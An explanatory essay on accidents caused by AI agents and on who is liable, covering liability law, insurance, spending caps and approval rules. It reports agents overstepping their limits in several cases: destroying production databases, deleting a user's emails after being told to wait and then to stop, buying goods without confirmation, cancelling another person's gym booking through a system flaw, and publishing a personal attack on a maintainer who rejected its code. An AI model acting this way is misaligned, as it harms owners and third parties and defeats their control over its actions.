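Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills. On 26 February 2026, his agent deleted the database that held two and a half years of students' work. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes the reasonable-looking steps that led to the deletion.

Grigorev was moving a small website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the site on the same set-up as his course platform, although the agent advised him to keep them apart. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes rented computers and keeps a record of what it has created. Grigorev had left that record on his old laptop, so Terraform did not detect the existing course platform and began building everything again.

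Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old record across for comparison. The agent replaced the new record with the old one without his noticing, so Terraform's list now contained the real platform. The agent said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command removed the database, the network and the automatic backups.

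To get a quick response, Grigorev bought a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon found a backup that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Without that backup, he would have permanently lost the records of older courses.

The software company PocketOS had a similar accident when an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted its database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access key on the user's computer. The key gave access to everything in the account, though Railway also offers keys limited to a single project.

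People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The agent used a direct connection for software, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that connection. Jeremy Crane, who founded PocketOS, blamed AI companies for connecting agents to important systems without checking that the connections were safe. Railway's account supports part of his criticism, since the company accepts that its design made the overly powerful key the easiest to choose.

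### Lost instructions and unwanted purchases

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people can connect to their email, messages and other accounts. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and screenshots, which show the agent continuing after she told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

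The news site Claw Times attributes this to a misinterpreted instruction, but Yue says the instruction was lost. The assistant had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, which removed her instruction to wait. Clearer wording would therefore not have helped.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw without trouble to prepare a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his messages, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that owners could give OpenClaw more authority than they realise.

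Agents have also spent money without permission. In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he wrote that he had logged Operator in to grocery services where he had saved his credit card. Operator bought a dozen for $13.19 without asking him, and fees and a tip brought the total to about $31. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

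### Harm to other people

In these cases the owner was the main victim and so had a strong reason to be careful next time. Owners have less reason to be careful when the harm falls on someone else.

An Australian man named Andrew asked OpenClaw to book gym classes for him. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and tested this by removing the person in first place. When Andrew told it to undo the change, it replied that it could not, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had used a similar story as a hypothetical in his talks before this happened.

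Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, partly because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published an article attacking him personally. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story about the affair that attributed AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it.

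Nobody could trace the agent's owner until he came forward, still anonymously, later that month. He called the project a social experiment and said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, but nobody can confirm this. Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters whether the owner intended the attack, because one person could attack thousands of people this way, either deliberately or through neglect. In court, though, intent could make a large difference, because deliberate harm usually carries heavier penalties than carelessness.

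These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many agents did similar work without incident. But inexperience is not a good explanation, because Yue works on AI safety, Andrew works in the AI industry, and Grigorev teaches the program that deleted his database.

### One mistake in many businesses

The shared errors that Hadfield and Koh warn about can also affect thousands of solo owners at once if they use the same model. Yue's accident shows how this could happen. Anyone who tested the same version of OpenClaw on a small inbox could have concluded that it was safe, then had it lose the same kind of instruction on a large one.

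Suppose 10,000 owners each have a 1% chance a year of causing $10,000 of harm. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 owners cause harm each year, and the total nearly always falls between $700,000 and $1.3 million. If instead a shared fault makes all of them fail together or not at all, each year has a 1% chance of $100 million in harm and a 99% chance of none. The yearly average is $1 million in both cases, but courts, repair services and insurers can cope far more easily with about $1 million of harm every year than with $100 million at once.

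A large retailer whose agents share a fault can switch them all off once one employee notices. Solo owners have no common manager, so each has to notice the fault or hear about it. But the developer or a platform can act for all of them, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by software.

### Who is liable

Medvi's founder honoured the prices that the company's chatbot invented. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but the airline refused the discount and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that Moffatt was entitled to rely on information from the airline's website, whether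 it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The ruling does not bind courts in the United States or the European Union, but similar reasoning appears there. In 2024, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible after its software wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register. The lack of human involvement did not excuse the service.

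Agency law makes employers answer for what their staff do at work, but it was written for people and organisations. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool, so the teapot shop's owner can't shift the blame to her AI agent. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

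She may still have other defences. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. A principal is also normally liable only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. That limit is easy to find when the instruction is "order forty boxes", but "make the shop profitable" could authorise almost anything.

Contract law gives her less protection. Under the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If her agent orders four hundred teapots from a supplier who had no reason to suspect a mistake, she will probably have to pay. In the EU, whether she has to pay depends on each country's contract law. Consumers there can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but that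 right doesn't cover an owner buying stock for her business.

Lawsuits over false statements that AI makes about people have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money. The journalist did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. An owner whose agent publishes an attack on a public website, where many people read it without any warning, would have a much weaker defence.

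A victim's ability to sue the developer depends partly on whether the law treats software as a product, because makers of defective products can be liable even if they were not careless. American states differ on this. In a preliminary ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. The parties later agreed to settle.

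The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI. It covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data, but not data used for professional purposes. It would therefore probably not cover Grigorev's course records or the damage to Shambaugh's reputation. It also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI.

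Software licences can leave the user with the whole loss. According to Claw Times, citing Business Insider, a user asked OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, for a refund after the software made errors in financial documents. Steinberger offered a full refund, but the user had paid nothing. The licence supplies the software "as is" and disclaims liability. Because it is an agreement with the user, it does not stop others, such as Shambaugh, from suing.

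### When the owner cannot pay

Winning a lawsuit is worth little if the loser has no money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause also has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose an agent at the teapot shop chooses a glaze, and each year there is a 1% chance that it overlooks a poisonous ingredient and causes $10 million of harm. Independent laboratory tests would cost $50,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $10,000 a year, so the tests would save society $90,000, well above their cost.

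The owner has $200,000 in assets, so she can't lose more than that. Her expected loss is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, without the tests and $200 with them. The tests save her only $1,800, so she skips them on financial grounds.

| Owner's assets | What the $50,000 tests save her on average | Worth buying for her? |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,800 | No |
| $2 million | $18,000 | No |
| $6 million | $54,000 | Yes |
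| $10 million | $90,000 | Yes |

The table assumes strict liability, under which she pays for the harm however careful she was. Under a negligence rule, she would pay only if she had skipped a reasonable precaution. That gives her slightly more reason to buy the tests, because they would remove her liability. In this example, the tests become worthwhile for her at $5 million in assets instead of about $5.6 million. At $200,000, they would save her only $2,000, so she would still skip them.

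Trading through a limited company can make the problem worse. If the company owns $5,000 and a court cannot reach her personal savings, the tests save her $45 under strict liability. But courts can often still hold her personally liable for her own carelessness.

Many owners would buy the tests anyway because they don't want to poison anyone or lose their reputation. Large companies sometimes escape liability too, by putting risky work in subsidiaries with few assets. But a business that could harm thousands of customers used to need staff, premises and equipment, so it usually had assets to lose. With agents, one person can do more work, and therefore more harm, without owning any more than before.

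### Limits outside the agent

A spending limit is the cheapest substitute for a finance department. *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, from the virtual card seller Privacy.com, describes how an owner can give an agent a card with a preset cap or one that works at a single shop. A card with a $10 cap would probably have declined the $31 egg order, even though Operator's own safeguard failed. Setting the limit takes the owner a few minutes, and the card will sometimes decline a legitimate purchase. The claim comes from a seller and not from a test, but the mechanism is simple, because the card company enforces the cap and the agent can't change it. A cap doesn't prevent damage to a database or someone's reputation.

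Requiring approval for irreversible actions covers more of the accidents but takes more time. If an agent asks ten times a day and each request takes two minutes to review, the owner loses 20 minutes of her 500-minute day. The rule also has to operate outside the agent, because an instruction that exists only in the conversation can be lost, as Yue's instruction to wait was.

Even an enforced approval rule might not have saved Grigorev's database, because the agent told him it was about to use the "destroy" command and he agreed with its reasoning. A second engineer might have asked which record Terraform was using. For an owner without colleagues, a way to undo mistakes is often more valuable than another approval step, because it still works when she has misunderstood the situation.

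Grigorev has since adopted both. His agents no longer run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. He keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and each night a program restores the latest one and checks that it works. He keeps the restored copy switched off during the day, so he pays only for its storage. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues for limiting what an agent can reach instead of trying to block every dangerous command. The PocketOS case supports him, since a key limited to one unrelated project could not have opened the database.

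Someone with Grigorev's skills can set up these measures. An owner who has never heard of Terraform would have to rely on her hosting company to build them in. The measures have been in place for less than a year at one small organisation, so the main evidence for them is that they would have interrupted a known accident.

Activity records are easy to keep but take time to read. Hui Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that markets need to know who authorised an agent's payment, what limits applied, whom it paid and whether the service arrived. Such records help people reconstruct an accident and decide who should pay, but they do not stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. The owner should store the records where the agent cannot edit them. Andrew learned about the cancelled gym booking only because his agent reported it, and another agent might have left it out.

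### Someone to hold responsible

Records are of little use to a victim who cannot find the agent's owner. Hadfield and Koh describe a possible rule that any agent making a contract or transaction must be registered to an identified person or organisation, who would be legally accountable for everything it did. They compare this to the requirement that companies register before they can sue in a state's courts.

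Registration might require only a form and a small fee from an honest owner, though nobody knows the price because the infrastructure does not yet exist. It is also untested for agents. A rule limited to contracts would not have covered the agent MJ Rathbun, which submitted code and published an article. People could also run open-source agents without registering them, so websites would have to turn unregistered agents away. Hui Gong notes that regulated finance already requires identity checks before anyone can open an account, whereas many cryptocurrency systems let software trade without them.

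Hadfield and Koh also consider making the agent itself a legal person, as a company is, so that victims could sue it directly. The agent would need assets that a court could seize. Unless the law set a high minimum for those assets, this would recreate Shavell's problem, because an owner could give a risky agent $1,000 and its victims would have only that to share.

Compulsory insurance deals with the missing money more directly. In the glaze example, full cover at cost would be $100,000 a year without the laboratory tests and $10,000 with them. An owner required to insure would pay a total of $60,000 for the tests and the cheaper policy, saving $40,000. She would not choose this herself, since being uninsured costs her only $2,000 on average. The requirement could close her shop if its yearly profit before these costs is below $60,000. That is harsh on her, but if she stayed open uninsured,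 her customers would bear expected losses greater than her profit.

The result depends on whether the insurer can check that she buys the tests. If everyone pays the same premium, insurance compensates victims but gives owners no reason to take care. Evidence from other industries fits this. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that replacing a state compensation fund with risk-priced private insurance reduced leaks from underground fuel tanks by more than 20%. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that wider car insurance coverage led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

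Agents are harder to insure than fuel tanks. Insurers have little history to set prices from, and a model can change from one month to the next. Agents can also share the same error, and an insurer that collects $1 million a year from the 10,000 owners cannot pay $100 million in the year when their agents all fail. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording from the data company Verisk for excluding generative AI from business liability policies. A small owner's existing policy may therefore not cover her agent.

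Making developers liable would give victims a defendant with money and put pressure on the companies that can fix a fault for all users at once. Small operators would pay for this through higher subscriptions. If a model caused an average of $20 of harm per user each year, its annual price would probably rise by about $20, and careful users would subsidise careless ones. Developers might also refuse to serve risky businesses. There is little direct evidence yet on how such liability affects AI developers.

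Full developer liability would also give owners less reason to take care. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep his two websites apart, but he overruled it to save a few dollars a month. He accepts that the accident was his fault. It would be hard to justify charging Anthropic the full cost of that decision, but easier to justify charging OpenAI for the eggs, because OpenAI had promised a confirmation step that failed.
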